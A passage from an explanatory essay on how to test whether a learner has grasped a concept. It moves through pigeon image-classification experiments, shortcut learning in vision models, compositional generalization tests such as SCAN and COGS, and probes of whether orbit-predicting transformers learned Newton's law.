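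These scores don't show what the birds were responding to. Herrnstein found the birds' errors reassuring. The birds missed people who were far away or partly hidden, and they sometimes pecked at goats, telephone poles, cars and bicycles. A distant telephone pole looks a bit like a person, but a car doesn't, so the pecking at cars suggests that the birds were also using things that tend to appear in the same pictures as people, which would be a shortcut.

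Researchers later tested this by cutting people out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds that the pigeons knew from pictures without people. Two birds that had earned food for pictures with people treated the composites as pictures with people, even when they had never seen the person before. Two others had earned food for pictures without people, and their responses to the composites fell between their responses to the two kinds of picture. In an earlier, similar test, birds had responded to the background. With so few birds, the results show little more than that pigeons can learn to respond to the people themselves but don't always do so.

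### Tissue slides and breast masses

*Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer* (Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) gives a clearer example of the difference between learning a category and remembering pictures. Four pigeons saw 24 microscope images of breast tissue, half benign and half malignant. They answered by pecking a blue or yellow button, and only correct answers earned food. Their accuracy rose from 50% to 85% in 15 days.

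After the birds had trained for five more days on rotated and mirrored versions of the images, the researchers mixed in 24 new ones. Either answer to a new image earned food, so the birds couldn't learn the correct answers from the test. On the first day of testing, they answered correctly for 87% of the familiar images and 85% of the new ones. Two of the birds had trained on the set the other two were tested on, so the result can't be due to one set being easier.

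Another four pigeons had to tell benign from malignant masses in X-ray images, which even trained radiologists find difficult. They trained on 20 images. After 80 days, two had reached about 80% correct and the other two about 60%. On the first day of testing, the four averaged 71% on the familiar images and 50%, which is chance level, on new ones. Over the next four days, they averaged 74% and 44%.

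Even the two better birds showed no reliable success with new masses. The difference between them and the other group was not clear from the training scores alone, because on their training images they had come close to the 85% that the other group reached with tissue. The birds with the masses had apparently memorised 20 pictures, each of which they had seen 480 times. Other experiments have found that pigeons can remember more than 1,800 pictures.

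The birds that sorted new tissue could still have been using a shortcut, because the malignant samples tended to be darker and have more contrast. Levenson and colleagues therefore trained four more pigeons on images in a single hue, with the brightness and contrast evened out. These birds also learned to sort the images, and they did better than chance on new ones, but worse than the birds that had seen full colour. So colour and brightness had helped, but the birds could also use other features.

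The images the birds found hardest included a benign sample densely packed with cells and a malignant one with relatively few. The birds may have been judging largely by how crowded the cells were. Crowding often accompanies cancer but isn't what makes tissue malignant, so the next step would be to test the birds on equally crowded benign and malignant samples.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

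Image classifiers have long relied on similar shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example. Researchers built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so that about 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and about 95% of the landbirds over land. A program that used only the background would be right about 95% of the time in training, but wrong about 95% of the time if every land background were swapped for water and vice versa.

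The other example is a program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The images often show a metal token that staff place on the patient to mark left and right, and tokens differ between hospitals. Pneumonia was much more common in X-rays from some hospitals than from others, so the token helped predict the diagnosis.

A conflict between two features can show which one a program uses. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always identified the pictures by shape, while a standard network usually identified them by texture.

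The newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have trained on so much material that nobody can list all the shortcuts they might have picked up. Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and looked for mistakes that a misleading feature could explain. They then generated pictures with and without that feature, keeping the correct answer the same. For example, two pictures might both show sunny weather, with someone holding an umbrella in only one of them. They kept an item only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

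That left 124 shortcuts, and they tested 15 models on them. OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50% of those about generated pictures with the misleading feature. Guessing would have scored about 41%. The scores are low partly because the researchers selected items that models got wrong. The results show that such shortcuts exist, but not how often they matter in ordinary use.

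Training a smaller model on some of the shortcuts made it better at resisting others. Its accuracy on original pictures with unfamiliar shortcuts rose from 35% to 78%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%. Some of its earlier success on ordinary questions had probably come from shortcuts.

By contrast, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) changed the feature that mattered. The researchers added a leg to pictures of animals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked five models to count. In a preliminary check, all five had been right about every unaltered picture. On altered pictures, including chessboards with a piece missing and modified optical illusions, their average accuracy was 17%. For the animals, it was 2%. About 76% of all their answers were the wrong answer the researchers had predicted, such as four legs for a five-legged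 puma.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with pairs of original and altered pictures. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78% on the originals to 47% on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 71% to 47%. The wrong answers shifted towards what is usually true. However, the prompts deliberately stated the usual fact before the question, which made the test harder than ordinary use. Both models also date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so any conclusion about a current model would require testing it on the same pairs.

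### What "outside the training data" means

A test on new cases is more demanding if the cases fall outside the training data, but "outside the training data" is hard to define. Researchers often say that a learner interpolates when it handles cases within the range of its examples and extrapolates when it handles cases beyond that range. Deep learning programs supposedly interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

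In an example Freeborn discusses, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network on the identity function, f(x) = x, using only even numbers. The network gave correct outputs for other even numbers but not for odd ones. People who see that 2 gives 2, 6 gives 6 and 10 gives 10 expect 7 to give 7.

The network failed because it received the numbers in binary, where every even number ends in 0. The last digit of the output was therefore 0 in every training example, and nothing in training linked it to the last digit of the input. Given 0111 (7), such a network tends to return 0110 (6).

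Whether 7 is outside the training data depends on how we describe it. It lies between 6 and 8 as a quantity, but its binary form has a 1 in a place where the network had only ever seen 0. The binary description, which is the one the network receives, matters most for predicting the failure. As with plus and quus, the examples also fit another rule, which is to copy every digit but the last and then write 0.

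In 2021, Randall Balestriero and colleagues proposed a definition of interpolation that doesn't rely on intuition. A new case counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a line, the hull is the segment from the lowest to the highest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

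By this definition, programs that work with photographs almost never interpolate. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so a new photograph is outside the hull if even one of its pixel values is higher or lower than in every training photograph. Suppose there are 10,000 training photographs. For any one of the 150,528 values, the new photograph has 2 chances in 10,001 of setting a record. If the values were independent, the chance of setting no record at all would be

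(9,999/10,001)^150,528,

which is less than one in ten trillion. Real pixel values are related to one another and often repeat, so this is only an illustration, but Balestriero and colleagues found that new images also fall outside the hull in practice.

If nearly every correct answer about a new photograph counts as extrapolation, then programs are good at extrapolating, but extrapolation in this sense is not impressive. A photograph could count as extrapolation just because one corner is slightly brighter than in any earlier photograph, which makes no difference to whether it shows a cat.

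The AI researcher François Chollet has suggested a different measure. He would call a new photograph interpolation if it lies between training examples along the manifold of natural photographs. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, and the manifold is the much smaller, curved surface that natural photographs occupy within the space of all arrangements. Averaging two photographs of cats pixel by pixel leaves this surface and produces a double exposure, much as a straight line from London to Tokyo leaves the Earth's surface and runs through rock. But one could follow the manifold from one cat to the other through a series of pictures that each show a possible cat.

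Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right. Most successful predictions extrapolate beyond the hull but come close to interpolating on the surface, and deep learning programs probably do poorly beyond the surface. This fits the evidence well, but it doesn't give a judge a practical test, because nobody can say where the surface lies for photographs of cats. If a program fails on a new picture, the judge may be tempted to explain the failure afterwards by saying that the picture must have been off the surface.

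A claim that a test case is new is more useful if it names the new feature. Someone with access to the training data could check the claim "It has never seen a cat in the snow." Barman and colleagues warn that some tests described as outside the training distribution may not be far outside it. They cite small networks, similar to language models and trained on simple numerical functions, that handled slightly unfamiliar numbers but failed sharply on more distant ones. A judge should therefore test cases at several distances from the training data.

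### The systematicity argument

A case can also be new because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used such combinations to argue against connectionism, the view that the mind is best understood as a network of simple connected units.

They first observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity, and it resembles what Evans's Generality Constraint requires. They explained it by saying that thoughts are built like sentences, from parts that can change places. If the mind has a part for John, a part for Mary and a way of representing who loves whom, it can form both thoughts.

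Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that it is just as easy to build a network that can represent only one of the two thoughts as one that can represent both. So even if the mind is a network, that doesn't explain why people can always think both. A connectionist could design the network so that its representations had parts that could be rearranged, but then it would only be a way of building the sentence-like system that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

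The best-known connectionist reply came from Paul Smolensky. If a network simply switches on a unit for John, one for Mary and one for loving, it does the same for both thoughts and can't tell them apart. Smolensky proposed multiplying the pattern for each person by a pattern for the role that the person plays, then adding the results. In the simplest version, this takes four units:

| | Lover | Loved |
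|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 |
| Mary | 0 | 1 |

This pattern represents "John loves Mary". For "Mary loves John", the ones and zeros are swapped. In more complicated patterns, each person and role is spread across all the units. No single unit represents John, but the network can still recover who loves whom.

Fodor and his supporters answered that Smolensky had shown how a network could be systematic but not why it would have to be. That objection is fair, but it also applies to programs that use symbols, since a programmer can write one with a rule for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". Neither design guarantees systematicity, so it makes more sense to ask which learners become systematic after which kinds of training.

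### Learning to jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed a task called SCAN in 2018 to find out. A network reads a command in simple English and must write out the actions it describes. For "jump twice after walk left", the correct output is "turn left, walk, jump, jump", because "after" means that the second half comes first and "walk left" means turning left and then walking.

Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the roughly 20,900 possible commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. They then trained networks on commands that used the other verbs in all kinds of ways but used "jump" only by itself. A person who knows what "jump", "walk twice" and "run twice" mean can work out what "jump twice" means. The networks got about 1% of the new commands with "jump" right.

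The networks did much better, at about 90%, when "turn left" was the command they had seen only by itself. Other training commands, such as "walk left", also included the action of turning left, so the networks had practised producing it in various places. In another test, the networks trained on commands that take up to 22 actions and then had to carry out commands that take more. Even the best network got only about a fifth of these right.

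Lewis and colleagues point out that if a function treats all items alike, one example of it gives as much information as all the examples we could make by replacing the items. A learner that treats verbs alike in this way can work out "jump twice" from "walk twice". The 2018 networks lacked this ability with "jump", because nothing in the networks or their training made them treat verbs alike.

Lake and Baroni next trained a network to recombine words, in work published in 2023. They gave it a long series of small invented languages. In each language, the network saw a few examples and had to interpret a new combination of the same words. For example, if "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant three times, "dax fep" would mean three red circles. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so memorising their meanings did not help.

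People who learned one of these languages interpreted about 81% of the new instructions correctly, and the network about 82%. Lake and Baroni had also trained the network to make the kinds of mistakes that people make. A network trained in a similar way on SCAN learned to recombine in the ways it had practised. It got fewer than 1% of the new "jump" commands wrong, but it failed all the commands that needed more actions than it had seen in training.

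Children spend years hearing familiar words in new sentences, so it isn't obvious that people can recombine words without training. This weakens the objection that a network doesn't count as systematic if it has to be taught to recombine. The result is a good answer to the claim that networks can't be systematic, but it answers Fodor and Pylyshyn less well, because they wanted to know why a thinker would have to be systematic.

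### Compositional tests since then

SCAN is no longer difficult for language models. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google prompted an OpenAI model to break each command into simpler ones and solve those first. With only 14 worked examples, it got over 99% of the longer commands right. But SCAN had been online since 2018, so it may have been in the model's training data. When a model has been trained on text from the internet, it is hard to know whether any combination of ordinary words is new to it.

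Researchers who want to be sure that a combination is new to a network usually train the network themselves and choose what to leave out of the training data. In the COGS test, for example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as the one who does something, and the network must then interpret a sentence in which someone likes the hedgehog. When COGS appeared in 2020, networks got at least 96% of familiar kinds of sentences right, but only 16% to 35% of the new kinds.

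In 2026, Barman and colleagues still cited SCAN, COGS and a similar test, CFQ, as evidence that accuracy drops substantially on new structures. Much of that evidence comes from older networks, but their own results on addition are more recent. The models they tested were nearly perfect on sums of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer sums. Many of the six proposed remedies they examined helped with longer sums but did not remove the collapse.

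Lewis and colleagues likewise wrote in 2025 that it was hard to find tasks that networks do badly, but that networks still struggled with inputs much longer than those in training. A network trained on lists of up to 20 items could still be expected to fail at 20,000, or well before that. Some designs do better, such as the networks of He and Wu, which went from strings of five symbols to a string of a million. Networks with suitable training can now swap one familiar part for another fairly easily, but many designs still have trouble applying an operation many more times than they did in training.

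The five-legged puma is also a new combination of familiar parts. The models in Vo and colleagues' experiment could recognise pumas and had learned the number five. Showing them examples of altered animals first, such as other five-legged pumas, didn't help. Combining the two was apparently harder for them in a picture than it would have been in a sentence, where nothing would have biased them towards answering four.

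### Failing without lacking the concept

People fail unfamiliar cases too. Most English speakers can't make sense of "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" on first reading, though it follows the rules of English grammar. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about the language, from performance, which is how the speaker actually uses it. Performance also depends on memory and attention. It would be unfair to attribute people's failures to limits on performance but count every failure by a program as proof that it lacks the concept.

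We also cannot excuse every failure, because then no test could show that a learner lacks a concept. The pattern of errors often helps to decide which failures to excuse. A learner that has the concept but fails because of poor attention or memory should also fail on familiar cases that are just as demanding. The pigeons that classified breast masses saw new and familiar images in the same sessions, so tiredness or distraction would have lowered both scores. They were right about 74% of the familiar images but 44% of the new ones. However, 20 images may have been too few for anyone to learn the difference from. In that case, the result is evidence about what these birds had learned, not about what pigeons can learn.

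The models in Vo and colleagues' experiment overwhelmingly gave the usual number, such as four legs for a five-legged puma. If they had merely been bad at counting, we would expect answers of three or six legs about as often as four. When the researchers removed the backgrounds of the pictures, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers that matched the usual fact fell from 76% to 35%. The backgrounds seem to have made the models more likely to rely on prior knowledge of the subject.

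When people had limited time, their scores on these pictures ranged from about 45% to 96%. Anyone judging a program should collect human scores under the same conditions before treating the program's failure as remarkable. Here, even the lowest human score was more than twice the models' average.

Giving the learner some help can show whether the difficulty lies in performance. With a pencil and enough time, most readers can work out what happened to the mouse. Sun and colleagues helped the vision-language models by enlarging or cropping the relevant part of the picture. This improved the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several other models or made them worse. When Yang and colleagues warned GPT-4o about misleading features, its accuracy on pictures with those features rose from 43% to 58%. Improvements like these suggest that the model had some of the ability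 but wasn't using it.

Vo and colleagues have stronger evidence of this kind. They trained a simple predictor on the output of the models' image-processing component, and it predicted the number of legs with 95% accuracy. That output therefore contained the information, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. This may be encouraging about what the models could do, but anyone who has to rely on their answers still gets "four".

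For tasks that can get longer, such as addition, Barman and colleagues suggest looking at how accuracy falls as length increases. Occasional slips would make it fall gradually. A sudden collapse just beyond the longest sums in training suggests that the learner never had a rule for sums in general.

This test is sensible, but it can mislead. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display also fails suddenly, and its display is clearly a limit on performance. One way to tell the difference is to train the learner on somewhat longer sums. A limit like the calculator's would stay at the same length, whereas a collapse that comes from the training should shift to longer sums. Barman and colleagues compared each model with its own longest training sums, and in every case the collapse came beyond that length.

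Even then, the learner may have the rule but be unable to read digits in positions it never saw in training. A judge can check by placing a short sum, such as 2 + 3, in those positions. If the learner gets it wrong there and right everywhere else, the long sums haven't tested whether it can add.

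## Testing on new questions about the same target

Besides testing a learner on new cases of the same question, a judge can ask a different question about the same target. Someone who understands a planet's orbit well enough to predict its position next month should need little help to work out its speed or how strongly its star pulls on it, because all three follow from the same few facts. A learner that has only matched the positions may have to learn the speed and the pull almost from scratch.

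*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases a test of this kind on the history of astronomy. Kepler described the planets' orbits very accurately as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Newton later found a law of force that explains the ellipses and much else. The paper tests whether a network that matches Kepler's accuracy in predicting orbits has also learned Newton's law.

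### A network that predicts orbits

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the x and y coordinates of every body once a week in half of the systems and once every six months in the other half. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It received no masses, speeds or forces.

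The network could predict orbits in solar systems that weren't in its training data, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The figure slightly overstates the network's skill, because planets move so little between records that a program that just repeated each planet's last position would already account for more than 99% of the variation. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that program's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

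### How the inductive bias probe works

The test examines a network's inductive bias, or which rules it prefers when several fit the examples it has seen. In Newton's physics, everything that happens next depends on the system's state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies). Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had grasped this should use the state to generalize from examples of any new physical quantity.

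They call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike other probes, it doesn't read anything off the network's internal activity. It retrains the network and examines the answers:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state.
2. Label a small set of examples with it, and retrain a copy of the network on them.
3. Record the copy's answers for inputs that had no labels.
4. Start again with a fresh copy and another invented quantity. For the orbits, the researchers did this 100 times, with 100 examples each time.
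5. Compare the answers in pairs. Two inputs with the same state should get the same answer every time, and two inputs with different states often shouldn't.

The probe checks whether the answers have the pattern that a rule depending only on the state would produce. It doesn't mark the answers right or wrong, because several such rules could fit 100 examples.

If the invented quantity is a yes or a no, there are two scores:

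R-IB = the share of same-state pairs that get the same answer

D-IB = 1 − the share of different-state pairs that get the same answer

The R stands for respecting state and the D for distinguishing it. Suppose we have four records. Two end with Earth in one particular state, but one of them is weekly and the other half-yearly. The other two end with Mars in a different state, again one weekly and one half-yearly. We retrain a network four times, giving each planet's state the label 0 or 1. Each time, the examples happen to be weekly records of Earth and half-yearly records of Mars, and the network picks up on the interval instead of the state. It gives these answers:

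| Labels in retraining | Earth, weekly | Earth, half-yearly | Mars, weekly | Mars, half-yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth 0, Mars 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earth 0, Mars 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Earth 1, Mars 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Earth 1, Mars 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has two same-state pairs, which makes eight in total. Only the four pairs in the first and last rows match, so R-IB is 4/8 = 0.5. Of the 16 different-state pairs, 12 match, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

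A network that labelled records by their state would give both Earth records the Earth label and both Mars records the Mars label. Its R-IB would be 1, and its D-IB would be 0.5 because the two states have the same label in half of the rows. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect for both. A network that output 0 for every record would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, which is why the test needs both scores.

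Networks can do fairly well on this kind of test. In one experiment, networks learned to predict the moves of a counter along a row of five squares, where the state is the square the counter is on. All of them predicted legal moves every time. The transformer's rescaled scores were 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, while an older kind of network got 0.78 and 0.92. The scores also seem to matter in practice, since networks that scored better on the board game Othello tended to learn to answer new questions about the board more easily.

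The invented quantities for the orbits were numbers, so the researchers measured how far apart the answers were and compared the results with those of a simple learner given the true state. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also retrained the network on a quantity that physicists care about, the gravitational force between a planet and its star:

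F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After retraining on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly.

The researchers then retrained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to look for the law that its answers followed. In symbolic regression, a program searches for a short formula that fits the data. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)). Neither of these includes the distance between the star and the planet, so under either one a star would pull on a planet equally hard wherever the planet was.

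For comparison, a simple learner with access to the true state predicted each force from the two most similar states in its examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the learner's predictions in all five samples.

The five formulas are good evidence that the network's answers didn't follow Newton's law. They are weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. All five samples came from a single retrained network, and symbolic regression always returns a formula. If no short formula fits the answers well, the formula it picks can easily change with the sample.

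The comparison is also fairer than it may look. The simple learner had the masses and the network had only positions, from which it couldn't have inferred a planet's mass, because that mass makes almost no difference to the planet's orbit. But the retraining examples included two known forces from every test system. Because the masses in a system don't change, one known force is enough to work out the others. For example, at twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal both masses. Its answers led to F ∝ m₁/e^r, which at least gets weaker with distance but still isn't Newton's law.

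### Coordinates without a map

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the network received the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word in a language model's vocabulary. Each token started out as a random list of 768 numbers, so neighbouring bins initially had no more in common than bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network had to learn the order of the bins from its training data.

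Training only partly restored the order. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the trained tokens and got an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. The force depends on the square of the distance, so it would be hard to predict from a rough representation of distance. Liu and colleagues accept that the network could have stored a better map in a form that a linear probe misses, and the network's very accurate predictions make that possibility worth taking seriously.

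Having more tokens makes the map harder to learn. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to a simpler test, in which a point swings back and forth along a line. It implies that a network with twice as many tokens needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. They therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried using ordinary numbers instead of tokens and found that they worked less well. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so small errors grow until the planet falls into its star or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

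### Two ways to continue an orbit

Even with this change, a network that received 100 past positions didn't represent force precisely. Liu and colleagues got a precise representation only when they cut the input to the last two positions. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the measurements that define the ellipse, such as its length and width:

| Past positions received | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
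|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

An R² of 0.9 sounds high, but it leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, compared with 0.1% for an R² of 0.999.

A network given only a planet's last two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the star's pull if it is to predict the next position well. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star at (0, 0), in units where G times the star's mass is 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If nothing pulled on it, it would repeat the same step and reach (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull shifts it by 0.2² × 1/1² = 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the planet's actual next position to three decimal places.

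With 100 positions, the network can instead work out which ellipse the positions lie on and continue along it, without calculating any force. This predicts better, especially far ahead. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. This makes sense, because errors in 100 positions partly cancel out, while an error in one of two positions directly affects the estimate of the planet's speed.

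So the network with the more precise representation of force made worse predictions. Dr Benchmark would choose the ellipse network and Dr Decode would probably choose the other. They disagreed in a similar way about LOOK-UP and EQUATION, but here neither network is a lookup table.

### What Kepler's way leaves out

Force isn't obviously deeper than the ellipse just because it came later. Newton showed that an inverse-square force produces elliptical orbits, but he also derived the force from the ellipse. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall a standard example from the philosophy of science. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. But only the height explains the other, because the shadow doesn't make the pole tall. Most people would likewise say that the force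 explains the ellipse. Posner and colleagues add that we value explanations that cover many observations with few principles, and Newton's law also covers tides and falling hammers.

Knowing a planet's orbit and knowing the law behind it help with different new questions. Suppose a star suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then be moving at exactly the speed needed to escape, and would never come back. Someone could work this out from Newton's law, but would get it wrong by continuing the old circle. The ellipse is more convenient for other questions, such as how close Mars comes to the Sun. That distance is a × (1 − e), where a is half the length of the ellipse and e is its eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle. With a = 1.52 times the Earth's average distance from the Sun and e = 0.093, Mars's closest distance is about 1.38 times the Earth's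 average. Calculating it from only the force and the planet's present motion takes more work.

Kepler's way is therefore a real grasp of the target, though a narrower one. Freeborn compares two programs trained on some of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fits a smooth curve to the planet's position in the sky against the date. It captures regularities such as the times when Mars appears to move backwards, but contains nothing about an orbit in space. The other models the orbit as an ellipse and adjusts the ellipse's parameters until the predicted positions match the observations. This gave an eccentricity of about 0.096 and a year of 687.05 days, both close to the modern values. Freeborn acknowledges that much of the credit may belong to whoever built in the ellipse. Liu and colleagues' networks had no built-in ellipse, which makes their result more impressive in this respect.

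A network that fails a test for Newton's law may still have another concept of an orbit. The inductive bias probe detects only the concepts it is set up to test for, which Vafa and colleagues list as a limitation. If the probe were rerun with quantities that depend only on the ellipse, such as the closest approach, a network that had learned orbits as Kepler described them might pass.

Liu and colleagues found ellipses in different networks, trained on ordinary numbers, so their result doesn't show that Vafa and colleagues' own network had learned them. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the inductive bias probe on their two-position network, so we don't know whether it could easily answer new questions about force. The star had the same mass in all of their orbits, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In this respect, the network resembles the program that multiplies by a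 fixed 4.9 and gives wrong answers for the Moon. If the star's mass varied, as it did for Vafa and colleagues, two positions wouldn't be enough to work out the force, because the same two positions could occur around a heavy star or a light one.

### Whether retraining measures what was there before

The most serious objection to the inductive bias probe is that retraining changes the learner. All 109 million of the model's parameters can change at once, which isn't much like asking a person a new question. A poor result might show only that this kind of retraining works badly.

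*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment. It left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to predict the force from the network's internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A similar predictor given only the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for some of the probe's accuracy. After full retraining, the correlation was 0.05. For Jupiter it was about −0.9, as if the Sun repelled the planet.

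Internò and colleagues also found a likely cause. The network was originally trained on systems whose stars had many masses, but it was retrained on systems whose stars all had the same mass. Retraining changed the network's later layers most, and the units that changed most became worse indicators of speed and distance. They conclude that the retraining overwrote the physics it was supposed to measure.

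This is strong evidence that the network contained information about force before retraining, but it doesn't show that the network had Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83 at best, well below what Liu and colleagues' two-position network achieved. Internò and colleagues also chose which layer to read by comparing results on the same 50 test sets, which probably inflates the score a little. When they applied symbolic regression to the probe's predictions, the best formula contained a 1/r² term and some leftover sine functions. In a simpler candidate, F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance.

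Retraining can also mislead in the other direction. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly. A linear probe found almost no usable information about the supernova's energy, and its predictions were off by 140% on average. After full retraining, the error fell to 18%, so the retraining had apparently taught the networks something they didn't have before. To guard against this, a judge can give the same retraining to an untrained network. Vafa and colleagues did so in the experiment with the counter, where the untrained transformer scored 0.27 for R-IB and 0.74 for D-IB. The trained transformer did better on R-IB and slightly worse on D-IB.

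Whether retraining a network on one kind of question helps it with other kinds can depend on which kind is used. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a network on seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The network never received the cities' coordinates, but Park could recover a map of the world from its internal activity. He then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and retrained the network on one kind of question about them. Retraining on distances let the network use the new cities only for distance questions, while retraining on angles improved its performance on all the other kinds of question too.

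The network had the same map at the start in both cases, so a failure after one kind of retraining doesn't show that a learner has no map. But a person who learned how far a new city was from several familiar ones could mark it on a map and then answer questions about angles. If a network can't do this, it can do less with its map than a person can, regardless of what a probe can read from it.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe may find several descriptions of the state in a network without showing which of them, if any, the network uses. This is the best reply they can make to Internò and colleagues. A linear probe on an unchanged network is therefore better evidence about whether the network contains a representation, while retraining is better evidence about whether it can readily put one to a new use.

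The result of retraining also depends on how the network first learned, so it can't be due only to damage from retraining. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on orbits, again with 7,000 bins, and then retrained each on 25 known forces per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted force from 1 (exactly right) to −1 (exactly backwards). The plain network averaged 0.34, the score it would get if every predicted direction were about 70 degrees off. A network that worked with positions relative to the star and had extra training in how each body's representation changes over time averaged 0.54.

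That is still poor, given that the force always points straight from the planet to the star. These force results come from a single training run of each network. But the network that learned force best was again not the best at predicting orbits, as another version had less than half its position error.

Language models can take examples in a prompt, so researchers can test them without retraining. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, and asked for the force at the rest. In their sample prompt, multiplying each known force value shown by the square of the distance r gives about 0.0212, so a physicist could fill in the others by dividing 0.0212 by r². Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression on those answers didn't recover Newton's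 law.

This test used three models from 2025 and only five solar systems. The prompt also called the values "outcomes" and never mentioned force. The models could surely have written down Newton's law if asked, so they may have failed to recognise that they needed it.

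## Testing whether the learner can state, invert and apply the relationship

The three language models that couldn't fill in the missing forces could still have recited Newton's law. People who can state a relationship can usually also apply it and work backwards through it. But a program can have any one of these abilities without the others, so a judge who tests only one may overestimate or underestimate what the program has learned.

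### Training on pairs alone

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether a learner can do more with a mapping than reproduce it. They further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that could already write programs, on 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 and 3x, each with a meaningless six-letter name. In one example, a short program printed kwoats(−75) and the correct output was −19, which is −75 divided by 4 and rounded down.

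The inputs ran from −99 to 98, and the model saw each input of each function about 13 times. It could therefore have given the right outputs from memory, as LOOK-UP does. The researchers then asked it what each function computes, and which input would produce a given output. Neither kind of question had appeared in training. They also let it practise combining eight of the functions, then tested it on combining the rest. The prompts contained no examples, and the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

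A model that answered "x + 14" to every question would be right about one function. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often the model gave each definition when they asked about a different function. A model that always chose one of the 19 definitions would score 1 in 19, or about 5%, on this baseline.

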